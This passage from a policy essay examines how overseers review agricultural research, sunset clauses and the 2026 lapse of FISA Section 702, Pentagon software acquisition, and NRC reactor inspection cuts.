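A 1998 law requires the project reviews at least every five years, with most reviewers coming from outside the service. A panel can accept a plan, ask for changes, or find it not feasible. Scientists whose plans do badly must revise them and return to the panel. If the revised plan also fails, the service can end the project.

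The project panel acts as a stage gate, while the retrospective panel reviews the program as a whole. The retrospective panel's weakness is that it measures the program against a plan that the program's own leaders wrote, so it can judge more easily whether they followed the plan than whether the plan was a good one.

### Why yearly results say little

Agricultural research can take decades to pay off. Plant breeders were working out how to cross inbred lines of corn before 1910, but the resulting hybrids covered less than 10% of Iowa's corn land in 1935. Four years later, they covered more than 90%. A review of the breeders' work in 1920 would have found almost no benefit to farmers.

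Julian Alston, Matthew Andersen, Jennifer James and Philip Pardey measured this delay for the United States in *Persistence Pays* (2010). They compared farm productivity in each state with research spending in earlier years and tried many possible curves for how the effect rises and fades. In the curve that fitted best, a year's spending affected productivity for 50 years, and the effect peaked after 24. The effect *k* years after the spending is proportional to

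(*k* + 1)⁹ × 0.7ᵏ.

The first factor grows as knowledge spreads and farmers adopt it, and the second shrinks as the knowledge goes out of date. Adding up the curve shows that only about 0.015% of the total effect arrives within five years of the spending and about 1% within ten, so reviewers could observe very little of it early on.

Those small percentages depend partly on which curve the economists chose, and others have estimated shorter delays. Huffman and Evenson used a curve that lasts about 35 years and peaks after roughly nine. Even so, less than 5% of the effect arrives in the first five years.

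Because of the delay, reviewers can undervalue or overvalue a station's work. If Congress closed every experiment station, farm productivity would hardly change for several years, and legislators could conclude that the stations had done nothing. A station that stopped doing useful work ten years ago could still take credit for rising harvests that resulted from its earlier research.

Losing patience with agricultural research would mean giving up high returns. *The Economic Returns to U.S. Public Agricultural Research*, a 2011 article by the same four economists, estimated that each dollar of research spending brought an average of $21 in benefits to the state that spent it, or $32 including benefits to other states. Because the benefits take so long to arrive, these figures amount to a return of 9% or 10% a year.

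Reviewers therefore have to use other evidence in the meantime, such as whether an experiment is well designed, whether scientists finished it, and whether breeders and other researchers use the results. To assess the final return, they have to look at work that began decades ago under managers who have since left.

### The farm bill

Congress is supposed to pass a farm bill about every five years to renew programs for farm support, conservation, food assistance and research. This gives legislators a regular chance to reconsider how the country organizes agricultural research, and they have sometimes done so. The 2008 law, for example, created both the agency that now awards research grants and its main competitive program.

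Congress has not kept to the schedule lately. The 2018 law expired in 2023, and Congress extended it three times but not again in the fall of 2026, according to *Farm Bill expiration leaves CRP in limbo* (JC Post, 2026). The last extension ran out on September 30. Crop insurance and food assistance continued, but the lapse left some research programs, among others, facing uncertainty, according to *Farm bill expiration leaves rural programs in uncertainty* (KXEL, 2026). House and Senate negotiators released an agreed text on December 6. As of December 8, Congress had not passed it, and some members objected to its terms on food assistance, according to *Farm bill complicates efforts to avert government shutdown* (Cameron, 2026).

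Much agricultural research continues even when a farm bill lapses. The Hatch Act has no expiry date, and Congress can keep funding competitive grants after their authorization ends. The programs at risk are mainly those that depended on money in the farm bill itself. Whether they survive depends little on the quality of their research, because food assistance accounts for most of the bill's cost and much of the debate over it.

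### Can a review change anything?

Critics of institutional review complain that the reviewers belong to the community they review. When CRENEL began work, POGO's *Energy Labs Feel the Heat as Their Effectiveness Is Examined* quoted an objection that two of CRENEL's members had consulting contracts with some of the laboratories. Defenders reply that hardly anyone else understands the work, and that an agency can exclude reviewers with a direct financial interest. This is a good answer for judging whether a project is sound, but a weaker one for judging whether the country needs it. Wheat geneticists on a review panel can spot a bad experiment in wheat genetics, but few are likely to recommend spending less on the subject. Farmers and taxpayers' representatives have a better claim to decide whether the work is needed, after hearing evidence from the geneticists.

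The 50 reports on the energy laboratories support the complaint that officials ignore recommendations. Sometimes, though, advice takes effect slowly and only in part. In 1972 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, criticized the quality of much agricultural research and called for more competitive grants. Congress authorized a competitive program in 1977. In 1989 the council asked for $500 million a year in another report. The next farm bill authorized that amount, but Congress appropriated only about $73 million for the first year.

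Reviewers rarely close an institution. Congress abolished the US Bureau of Mines in 1996 during a campaign to cut spending, and other agencies took over some of its research. The Agricultural Research Service ended work at ten locations in 2012 to save money. In July 2025 the Department of Agriculture announced that it would leave the service's large research center in Beltsville, Maryland, as part of a plan to move staff away from the Washington area. A laboratory that excels in its reviews may therefore be no safer from closure than one that does badly.

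Defenders can point out that an overseer can threaten to replace a laboratory's operator without threatening to close the laboratory. In 1997 the energy secretary dismissed the group of universities that had run the Brookhaven laboratory for 50 years, after a leak of radioactive tritium from one of its reactors became public. Brookhaven stayed open under a new operator. CRENEL found that by 2015 Brookhaven had a much stronger relationship with DOE than a decade earlier, but that improvement came too late to be credited mainly to the dismissal.

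The same year, a review itself led a laboratory to change one of its facilities. DOE asked an outside panel to compare its four large machines that produce X-rays for research, and the panel gave the lowest priority to the Advanced Light Source at Berkeley. The laboratory replaced the facility's director and changed its scientific program, and in 2000 a second panel reached a much more favorable conclusion. The four machines did similar work and drew on the same budget, so DOE could have acted on the ranking by moving money from one to another without closing a laboratory.

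## Sunset clauses: how they work and what the evidence shows

The Department of Energy could ignore more than 50 reviews of its laboratories partly because the laboratories stayed open whatever the reviewers wrote. A sunset clause removes that protection by ending a law, power or agency on a set date unless its supporters win a vote to keep it.

Legislatures have long passed laws that expire unless renewed. England's Mutiny Acts worked this way, and by the mid-1770s most American colonial legislatures had standing committees to report on the renewal of temporary laws, according to Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Gersen points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing, but that this default matters a great deal because passing anything takes so much effort.

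### Provisions that look like sunset clauses

Many laws contain dates, but only some of those dates cause a provision to expire if legislators do nothing.

| Provision | If legislators do nothing |
| --- | --- |
| Sunset clause | The law, power or agency ends. |
| Review clause | The law continues, even if everyone ignores the review. |
| Time-limited appropriation | The money stops, but the legal authority remains. |
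| Moratorium | The ban ends, and the banned activity may resume. |

The Quadrennial Defense Review came from a review clause rather than a sunset clause, so a weak review had no consequences for the Pentagon. Congress also sets expiration dates on many of its authorizations to spend money, but these rarely work as sunsets because Congress can keep appropriating money after the dates pass. The Congressional Budget Office found that in fiscal 2024 Congress gave more than $500 billion to activities whose authorizations had expired.

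A sunset clause can also end a restriction, so whether it makes government more or less cautious depends on what expires. When a restriction has an expiry date, its opponents only have to wait. The 1994 ban on certain assault weapons lapsed after ten years, despite proposals in Congress to make it permanent. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew a program that required chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists. One senator blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the program expired a few days later.

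### The agenda-setter model

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out how a default affects bargaining. Their typical case was a school board that proposes a budget, which local voters can accept or reject but can't amend. If they reject it, the schools get a fallback budget fixed by law. The board can get a larger budget approved when the fallback is worse for voters.

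The same reasoning applies to a committee in a legislature. Suppose the strength of a surveillance power runs from 0 to 10 and now stands at 8, the level the responsible committee prefers. The committee decides which bill reaches the floor, and the other legislators can only vote yes or no. The result then depends on the median legislator, the one in the middle when all are ranked by the strength they prefer. That legislator accepts any bill that is at least as close to their preferred strength as the reversion outcome is.

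If the law is permanent, the power stays at 8. The median legislator may want 3, but the committee never sends the floor a bill that would lower it.

Now suppose the power will lapse to 0 without a vote. For a median legislator whose ideal is 3, a lapse is as bad as a power of 6, since both are 3 points away. They will accept anything up to 6 and reject anything higher, so the committee has to offer 6.

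If the median legislator's ideal is 5, a lapse is 5 points away and a power of 8 is only 3 points away, so the legislator prefers 8 to a lapse. The committee can therefore offer 8 and get it, as it would if the law were permanent.

| Median legislator's ideal | Strength if the law is permanent | Strength if it would lapse to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 |

The dividing line is 4, halfway between no power and the current level of 8. If the median legislator's preferred level is below 4, they would rather lose the power than keep it at 8, so the committee has to compromise. If it is above 4, the committee knows the median legislator won't let the power lapse. A sunset clause therefore moderates a power only when the median legislator could tolerate losing it. Few legislators could tolerate losing an army, which is why expiring army laws have done so little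 to limit the size of armies.

The reversion outcome, or fallback, need not be zero, because older laws may still provide a weaker version of the power. If the median legislator's ideal is *m* and the fallback is *r*, with *r* below *m*, the most the legislator will accept is 2*m* − *r*. With an ideal of 5 and a fallback of 3, the maximum is 7, so the committee can no longer get 8. A decent fallback helps those who want to limit a power because it makes a lapse easier to accept.

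The rules for amending bills matter at least as much. If legislators could amend the committee's bill, they would change it to whatever the median legislator wanted. In the case where the committee otherwise gets 8, the power would fall to 5, even though the median legislator would never have let it lapse. The expiry date forces the committee to bring a bill to the floor, but legislators also need the right to amend it.

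Real legislators care about many things and don't know how much harm a lapse would do. Still, the model has some support. In later studies of Oregon school districts, Romer and Rosenthal found that spending tended to be higher where the fallback budget was very low.

Another example is the National Security Agency's collection of records of most Americans' phone calls, under a part of the Patriot Act that was due to expire in June 2015. Two official reviews had found that the program did little to stop terrorism, and many members of Congress were therefore willing to lose it. The Senate's leaders wanted to renew the law unchanged but couldn't get the votes. The provision lapsed for about a day before Congress passed a version that ended the bulk collection.

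### Gersen's case and Kysar's objections

Gersen's main argument for temporary laws is that legislators have to respond to new dangers before they know much about them. A temporary law lets them act now and sets a date for using what they have learned since. It also makes experimenting easier, since ending a failed experiment doesn't require a repeal. He thinks temporary laws are especially suited to newly recognized risks, and uses the response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 as his example.

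Sunsets also shift power from the executive to the legislature. In the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry objected to a revenue law with no expiry date because the president or a single chamber could block its repeal. With an expiry date, the president can't keep the law in force by vetoing a repeal, and needs both chambers to vote to renew it.

Hamilton expected a bad policy to be harder to sustain through repeated votes than through a single one. Gersen calls this plausible but not obviously correct. Legislators may pass a law more readily because it is temporary, and then examine it less closely when it comes up for renewal.

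Rebecca Kysar, a tax scholar, is much more hostile to sunset clauses. In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) and *Lasting Legislation* (2011), she argues that expiry dates give lobbyists and legislators a reason to keep meeting. A company with a permanent tax break has less reason to keep paying lobbyists to defend it. If the break expires every two years, the company has to lobby for each renewal, and legislators can expect campaign donations each time.

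Congress, for example, created the US tax credit for research in 1981 as a temporary measure and extended it 16 times before making it permanent in 2015. The credit was supposed to encourage long-term research, but companies planning that research could never be sure the credit would still exist, and they spent decades lobbying for its renewal.

Her other main objection is that expiry dates create false savings. Congress usually counts the cost of a tax cut over ten years. A cut that costs $100 billion a year counts as $1 trillion if it is permanent, but only $500 billion if it expires after five years. Legislators can pass the temporary version and renew it later. Congress did something close to this with the tax cuts of 2001, and again in 2017, when it made most of the cuts for individuals expire after 2025. When Congress made those cuts permanent in 2025, the Senate measured the cost against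 a baseline that assumed they would continue anyway, so its estimate left out most of the cost of extending them.

Gersen and Kysar are partly talking about different laws. Kysar's budget objection is strong for tax cuts but hardly applies to a police power, which has little effect on the official deficit. Her lobbying objection applies more widely and is most serious for a law that restrains a well-organized industry, since the industry can get what it wants if Congress merely runs out of time. They disagree mainly about what happens at renewal. The extra votes are worthwhile if legislators examine the evidence closely, but Kysar is right if they renew out of habit or sell the renewal.

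### What the American states found

Colorado passed one of the first general sunset laws in 1976, and about three dozen states had one by the early 1980s. Most of these laws put expiry dates on agencies, often the small boards that license occupations. Supporters expected legislators to close the useless agencies. By 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws, usually because the reviews took a lot of work and led to few closures.

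Texas has kept its sunset process going since 1977. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public reviews most state agencies about every 12 years. The agency first explains in writing what it does and why. The commission's staff spend months checking this account and talking to people who deal with the agency, then publish recommendations. After a public hearing and a vote by the commission, the legislature considers a bill to renew the agency, usually with changes. If no bill passes, the agency normally has a year to wind down.

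By the commission's own count, this process has abolished about 40 agencies and merged about 50 more into others. The legislature has adopted roughly four-fifths of the commission's recommendations since 2001. The reviewers of the energy laboratories were much less successful. The expiry date probably explains part of the difference, because legislators have to pass a bill about each agency anyway. Having legislators on the commission must help too. But the four-fifths figure gives small and large recommendations equal weight, and the commission may avoid proposing what it knows the legislature will reject.

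Texas legislators have also used expiry dates as leverage on other issues. In 2017 the state senate held back a bill to renew several agencies, including the board that licenses doctors, though nobody seriously wanted Texas to stop licensing doctors. The senate's leader wanted a special session on other matters, including a bill on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor called the session, and legislators renewed the agencies there, but the bathroom bill failed.

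In 2019 the legislature let the state plumbing board lapse when the two chambers could not agree on merging it into a larger department. Governor Greg Abbott kept the board operating by executive order, using his emergency powers after Hurricane Harvey, which had struck two years earlier. The legislature renewed the board in 2021.

In Idaho, all state regulations expired every year unless the legislature renewed them, which it normally did in bulk. In 2019 the two chambers quarreled and adjourned without doing so. More than 8,000 pages of rules expired, and Governor Brad Little chose which ones to bring back. Sunset clauses are supposed to strengthen the legislature, but if a deadline passes by accident, the executive may end up deciding what to keep.

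### A very large estimate

In *An Iridescent Sunset* (2025), published in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*, Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt tried to measure the economic effect of state sunset laws. They used state data from 1963 to 2022 and separated laws under which agencies expire from laws under which regulations expire. They treated Idaho's reset as a separate type because the governor led it.

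One method compares economic changes in states that adopted a sunset law with changes over the same years in states that had not. The other builds a weighted mix of other states whose combined economy tracked the adopting state's before the law, then uses that mix to estimate what would have happened without the law.

Adopting a sunset law was associated with an average rise of about 27%, or roughly $9,000, in real output per person within ten years, according to Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute. Most of the rise came in the first five years. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* gives a range of 27% to 60% for laws that put expiry dates on agencies.

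These numbers are hard to believe as effects of sunset laws, which require reviews of bodies such as barbers' and plumbers' boards. A 27% gain over ten years is about 2.4% a year, more than output per person in the United States normally grows from all causes combined.

The states that adopted sunset laws early also differed from the others in ways that could affect their economies. Alaska passed its law in 1977, the year oil began to flow through the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana passed theirs at about the same time, when high oil prices were making all four states richer. A researcher who compared them with states that produced little oil could wrongly attribute some of the boom to sunset laws.

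The two economists found something similar in their own checks. When they left out states without a good match, the average effect became meaningfully smaller. According to Quandt's summary, a subset of states drives the largest estimates. The effects were small or even negative for some groups of adopters.

There is less evidence on laws that make regulations expire, because only four states are in that group. Tennessee did best, with output per person ending up about $3,000 above that of the comparison mix. Under its 1991 law, new rules expire within about a year unless the legislature renews them. The results for New Hampshire and Utah were positive but statistically inconclusive, and Idaho's reset was too recent to judge. Because only one of the four states showed a clear gain, that gain could easily be due to chance.

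Jones and Quandt also have a professional stake in the subject. Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes this kind of reform, and Jones works for Vulcan Technologies, which sells software for reviewing regulations. The study may still be right, and they have published their data and code for others to check. But an estimate this large needs independent confirmation before a government adopts a sunset law based on it.

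Their explanation of the pattern is more believable than the size they report for it. They think the first round of reviews clears out a backlog of useless agencies and rules, after which agencies learn how to survive a review and the process becomes routine. The states that gave up on sunset laws after a decade had a similar experience. If this is right, legislators should expect a sunset law to do most of its good early.

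### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the best current test of a sunset clause on a major government power. It lets US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification that sets out the procedures, and a special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, can approve it for up to a year. The agencies then don't need a court order for each target.

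The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collect messages between those targets and Americans, and the FBI can search these messages without a warrant. Critics in both parties want to require a warrant for these searches. Intelligence officials reply that they often run them early in an investigation, before they have enough evidence to get a warrant.

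Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date in 2008 and a new one at each renewal.

| When Congress acted | New expiry date |
| --- | --- |
| July 2008 (original law) | End of 2012 |
| December 2012 | End of 2017 |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 |
| December 2023 | April 2024 |
| April 2024 | April 20, 2026 |
| April 2026 (two short extensions) | April 30, then June 12, 2026 |

Congress has changed Section 702 mainly when renewing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The 2024 renewal required FBI staff to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before most searches for Americans' communications. It also required penalties for improper searches and yearly training, and banned collecting messages that merely mention a target.

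The number of these FBI searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 law can't account for the whole drop, because it partly codified procedures the FBI already had. The approaching deadline may have encouraged the FBI to tighten those procedures, though that is hard to prove.

Renewal also gave supporters of the power a chance to expand it. The same 2024 law widened the range of companies that the government can order to help and added international drug trafficking to the subjects agencies may collect intelligence on. The simple model does not allow for this because it assumes the committee already has the strength it wants.

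### How Section 702 expired

By early 2026, President Trump wanted an extension with no changes. House Judiciary Committee Chairman Jim Jordan had supported a warrant requirement in 2024 but now thought that year's reforms had made a huge difference, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). But enough other members still wanted changes to the law that they could block an extension. In April, the House rejected both an unchanged 18-month extension and a five-year extension with some changes (Mondaq, *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*, 2026).

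U.S. Congress' *H.R. 8322* (2026) instead moved the expiry date from April 20 to April 30. On April 29 the House passed a three-year extension, but the Senate didn't take it up. With hours left, both chambers agreed to another delay, which the House passed 261 to 111, according to The Washington Times (2026). That bill, U.S. Congress' *S. 4465* (2026), did little except change the expiry date to June 12.

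In early June, Republican and Democratic negotiators reached a deal to reform the law and extend it for three years. Cotton and Grassley (2026), the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, thought the deal would have won nearly 70 of 100 votes there. It collapsed within days, and the two chairmen blamed the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. Democrats were angry that Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing finance official and political ally, as acting director of national intelligence, and did not want to give him the power to search Americans' messages.

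On June 11 the House rejected a bill to extend the law to July 2. The vote was 198 to 218, with 19 Republicans against the bill and only seven Democrats in favor, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The next day Section 702 expired for the first time since Congress passed it.

Collection under Section 702 continued after the law expired. The surveillance court had approved a new one-year certification, which the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) dates to March 17. A grandfathering clause keeps existing orders in force until they run out, even if the authority behind them has expired, so the agencies could go on collecting for about nine more months.

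Members of Congress disagreed about whether this would work. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said no court had tested the theory. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, said a court had. In 2008, after the law that preceded Section 702 expired, Yahoo refused to obey an order issued under that earlier law, and the surveillance court ruled that the order still stood.

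Himes was right that nobody had tested the present clause, but the 2008 ruling is a close precedent. The clause is also stronger now and lets companies keep their protection from lawsuits when they obey existing orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). A company that refuses can face fines of $250,000 a day or more.

After the certification expires, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This fallback could hardly cover 350,000 targets. Cotton and Grassley had asked the White House to look for other lawful ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order could raise the reversion outcome without a vote in Congress, much as Governor Abbott's order did for the plumbers.

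### How grandfathering weakened the deadline

Before June 12, the two sides argued about what would happen if Congress did nothing. Supporters of the law warned that the intelligence agencies would "go dark". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that about 65% of the president's daily intelligence briefing depended on Section 702. *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*, a collection of statements from the Senate Republican Leader, quotes the country's top general as saying that losing it would increase the risk to US forces. The Brennan Center told members of Congress that nothing would go dark until the following March.

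In the agenda-setter model, that argument matters because the committee's bargaining position depends on the fallback. In the earlier example, the power was at 8 and the committee wanted to keep it there. Without grandfathering, the power would have fallen to 0, or close to it, on June 12, but grandfathering kept it at 8 for another nine months.

If the median legislator's ideal was 3, a hard deadline would have forced the committee to offer 6 in June 2026. With grandfathering, the committee could wait, because the power stayed at 8 if it did nothing. Even if it offered 6 the following March, the power's average strength over the two years after June 2026 would be (9 × 8 + 15 × 6) ÷ 24 = 6.75, compared with 6 under the hard deadline.

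If the median legislator's ideal was 5, grandfathering instead helped opponents of the committee's bill. Under a hard deadline, that legislator would have accepted 8 to avoid a lapse. With nine months of collection guaranteed, they could vote no in June without losing anything immediately, and hope for a better offer later. If members believed this, one would expect them to reject an extension.

Both sides therefore had less reason to settle. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported in July that members who had called renewal urgent were in no hurry, and described continued collection as one likely reason. Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman, told Roll Call that the program was "sort of dark, it's not really dark".

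Grandfathering can't fully explain what happened. Democrats who normally supported Section 702 voted against the extension because of Pulte. Trump then said he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his voter identification bill. These disputes about other subjects might have blocked a deal under a hard deadline too, but members would have taken a much greater risk by letting that happen.

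Grandfathering also moved the effective deadline past an election. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and the new Congress will have about ten weeks to act before the certification expires in March. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants to renew the law before the new members arrive. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports him saying that if Congress waits, it will pass "a very different 702". In the model's terms, he seems to expect the median legislator to move from about 5 to about 3, in which case the committee could get 8 from the old Congress but only 6 from the new one.

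Some supporters want to put the renewal into the yearly defense authorization bill, which would change the bargaining again. Suppose the median legislator's ideal is 3, and losing the defense bill would be as bad for them as moving the surveillance power another 3 points from that ideal. Rejecting the package would then be as bad for them as a power 6 points from their ideal, instead of 3, so they would accept a power as high as 9 and the committee would get the 8 it wants. More than 25 civil liberties groups wrote to Congress on November 12 to oppose adding the extension in the final negotiations over the defense bill, where members would have little chance to debate or amend it.

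In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Senator Ron Wyden, who has long wanted a warrant requirement, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). As of December 4, Congress was still considering renewal through the defense bill, and the collection was continuing under the March certification.

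Letting some activity continue after a law expires gives agencies time to close operations safely and assures companies that they won't be punished for obeying an order that was lawful when they received it. But a grace period should last only as long as the shutdown takes. The one for Section 702 depends on the date of the last certification, so the government can lengthen it by getting a new certification shortly before the law expires. Congress could instead have let existing orders run for, say, 60 days while the government moved the most important targets to individual court orders. The June vote would then have been much closer to a real decision about whether to keep the power.

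## Oversight of work that is released but never finished: software, reactors and medical devices

Before a power's expiry date, legislators must decide whether to renew it, and at each stage gate, overseers must decide whether a project continues. Both methods work best when what was approved changes little before the next decision. Some products keep changing while people use them, so an approval soon applies to a version nobody runs any more. If a team updates a product every week and an overseer approves it once a year, 51 of the year's 52 versions go out without a review.

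A product that is released but never finished fits neither the bounded project nor the standing program. Each release looks like a small bounded project, but another version always follows. Budgets and five-year reviews, which suit standing programs, are too slow to catch one bad update. Overseers have faced this problem with defense software, nuclear reactors and medical devices that use machine learning.

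### The case against milestones for software

The Pentagon's milestones for weapons are based on the assumption that engineers can settle the requirements, then design the product, then build it. Programmers call this the waterfall approach. Delivering software this way could take more than ten years, according to GAO's *Defense Software Acquisitions* (2023), and by then users may need something else. In Agile development, the main alternative, programmers give users a working version in less than a year and add to it based on their feedback.

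Congress ordered a study of the problem from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. McQuade, Murray and colleagues (2019) argued in *Software Is Never Done* that the military can develop, buy and maintain hardware in sequence, but that software is "an enduring capability" that needs continuous improvement. They wanted managers to judge software efforts mainly by speed and cycle time. They thought slow approval was itself dangerous because it kept useful tools from soldiers. They admitted that little of this was new, since a 1987 study had "pretty much said it all".

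Their case against fixed lists of requirements is strong, because a list written years before delivery is mostly a guess about what users will want. Their case against outside review in general is weaker. A fast team can correct a mistake quickly, but only after somebody notices it, and an overseer can't judge from the team's speed how likely that is. The board's answer was to replace milestone reviews with continuous oversight based on automated data.

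### What replaced the milestones

Congress told the Department of Defense to create a separate acquisition route for software, and the department published the rules in October 2020 as *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway*. The route keeps one approval gate, before full development begins, when a senior official must approve a short statement of what users need, an agreement that commits users to take part, separate plans for buying and testing the software, and a cost estimate.

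The team must then show, within a year of first committing money, that the software works well enough for real operations, and it must deliver new capabilities at least once a year from then on. Every year, the users and the office that asked for the software also judge whether the improvements came in time and were worth the investment. Officials use this value assessment when they decide on further funding. Between assessments, the team tracks its speed, quality and security, with automated tools where possible.

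The Pentagon has also changed how it approves software security. Normally, a senior official examines a system, accepts the remaining risk and authorizes it to run, often for about three years. Under a continuing authorization, the official instead approves the people, tools and process that produce the software. Automated checks then provide real-time evidence of the software's security, as GAO's *Software Acquisition* (2023) explains. The team can release a new version without waiting for another full security review.

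### What overseers can no longer see

The Pentagon doesn't treat programs on the software pathway as major programs, however much they cost, so the Nunn-McCurdy breach rule doesn't apply to them. They must update their cost estimates every year, but they have no fixed baseline to compare the estimates with.

Suppose the estimated total cost of a program rises by 10% at every yearly update. Someone who compares each estimate only with the previous one will never see growth above 10%. After five updates, though, the estimate is 61% above the first, which would be a critical breach if it were a weapon's unit cost. Some of the increase may be justified because users asked for more, which is why a fixed baseline suits software badly. But somebody still has to track the cumulative growth and ask whether the whole program is worth the money.

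It isn't clear who would do that. Programs send data to the Pentagon's acquisition office twice a year, but under the 2020 rules the office uses it to study how well the pathway works, and the data "will not be used for program oversight". Acquisition Talk's *New defense policy released for Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020) expected the yearly value assessments to become the basis for oversight and reporting. Users are good judges of whether software helps them, but less so of its cost, since they don't pay for it and may not know what else the money could buy.

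Congress has also been wary. It let eight software programs use a single budget for development, purchase and maintenance, which normally have separate ones. In late 2022, appropriators encouraged the Pentagon not to propose more such programs until it could collect data on whether the arrangement improved performance.

GAO found 49 programs on the pathway in March 2023, when the Pentagon was still working out how to oversee them. Later that year it found a bigger gap in oversight off the pathway. The Pentagon had written rules for overseeing Agile development on the pathway, but not for aircraft, ships and other weapons whose software teams also used Agile. In 2024 GAO found that four of ten defense software programs it assessed did not comply with existing requirements on Agile metrics and tools, according to ExecutiveGov (2024).

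In March 2025 the defense secretary made the pathway the preferred route for all software development, including software inside weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) counted 51 costly weapon programs that used modern software methods, but only three were on the pathway, up from none a year earlier. Two of the three had joined after their five-year prototyping efforts ran out. GAO warned that the other 48 may lack effective oversight of software delivered in increments. The Pentagon was rewriting its rules, but GAO still listed its own 2023 recommendations as open.

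GAO's figures suggest that teams working on the costliest weapons have changed how they write software while their overseers still use procedures designed for hardware. Among these weapons, this seems to be a more common problem than the one critics of the pathway worry about, which is that overseers will lose track of programs that leave the milestone system.

### Nuclear reactors between licenses

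A reactor changes more slowly than software, but over several decades its operator replaces pumps, control systems and most of the staff, while the original metal and concrete age. The first license for a US reactor lasts up to 40 years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can renew it for 20 years at a time. The license sets the plant's operating limits, but regulators need other ways to find out what happens at the plant during those years.

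The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant to watch the operators and check equipment and repairs. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) gives three reasons for keeping them there: they observe the plant every day, respond quickly to events and detect problems early. A resident inspector might notice a growing backlog of repairs long before anything breaks, which is one reason people have proposed stationing evaluators inside AI companies.

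Inspectors who stay at one site for years may come to see things as its staff do, so the NRC limits how long they can stay. At sites that process nuclear fuel, the NRC has raised the limit from seven years to ten and added guidance on staying objective.

US rules have also long required operators to notify the NRC within hours of a serious problem and to send a written analysis, usually within 60 days. These reports can reveal patterns that an inspector at one plant would miss, such as the same model of valve sticking at three plants. But a report arrives only after something has gone wrong, and only if the operator recognizes that it has to report the event.

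Many other countries add a periodic safety review about every ten years. The operator reassesses the whole plant against current standards as well as those in force when it was built. A French reactor's license has no fixed end date, so this review is the main occasion for deciding whether the reactor may keep running and what its operator must improve. In 2021 the French regulator used the review to set conditions for running the country's 32 oldest reactors beyond 40 years.

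A review of this kind can find a problem that inspectors and event reports miss. Suppose engineers estimated the worst likely flood in 1975 from a short record of river levels, and better data now point to a higher one. The plant complies with its license, so an inspector has no violation to record, and the operator has no event to report until a flood occurs.

The United States has no such ten-year review. Its license renewals concentrate on aging equipment, and the NRC adds requirements when it sees a reason to. It must generally show that a new requirement would improve safety substantially and be worth the cost. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it asked every US plant to recalculate its flood and earthquake risks using current methods. A ten-year review could have prompted the same work without an accident. But such reviews are slow and expensive, and they can't replace on-site inspectors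 because a plant can deteriorate a good deal in ten years.

### The NRC's cuts to inspection

The NRC has cut back its inspections. A 2024 law required it to work more efficiently, and a 2025 executive order directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants. In July 2025 its inspectors began doing the minimum number of checks allowed under each procedure. They had normally aimed for a number between the minimum and the maximum.

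The commissioners approved larger cuts on March 25, 2026. Together with the 2025 changes and a separate plan for security, these cuts reduce routine inspection by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) reported a drop from 2,018 to 1,245 inspection hours a year at a typical plant.

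The resident inspectors will stay, but their work will change somewhat. The NRC kept eight of their inspection procedures and dropped five, moving the most important parts of those five into other procedures, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Residents will also take over some work from specialists based in regional offices. A team of engineers will inspect each plant every three years instead of every year, under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

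In April the NRC's commissioners approved a plan that roughly halves the resources for security inspection (NRC, 2026). By 2028 plant operators will take over from the NRC in leading the mock attacks that test a plant's guards, and the NRC will observe (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026).

The NRC's staff had evidence that plants have become safer. Events that could have led to a serious accident have fallen by about 60% since 2000, and emergency shutdowns have roughly halved, despite a slight recent rise. This supports some reduction in inspection, but plants improved under the old level of inspection, so the evidence can't show how they will perform with much less. The staff acknowledged that they could not calculate exactly how many hours effective oversight needs.

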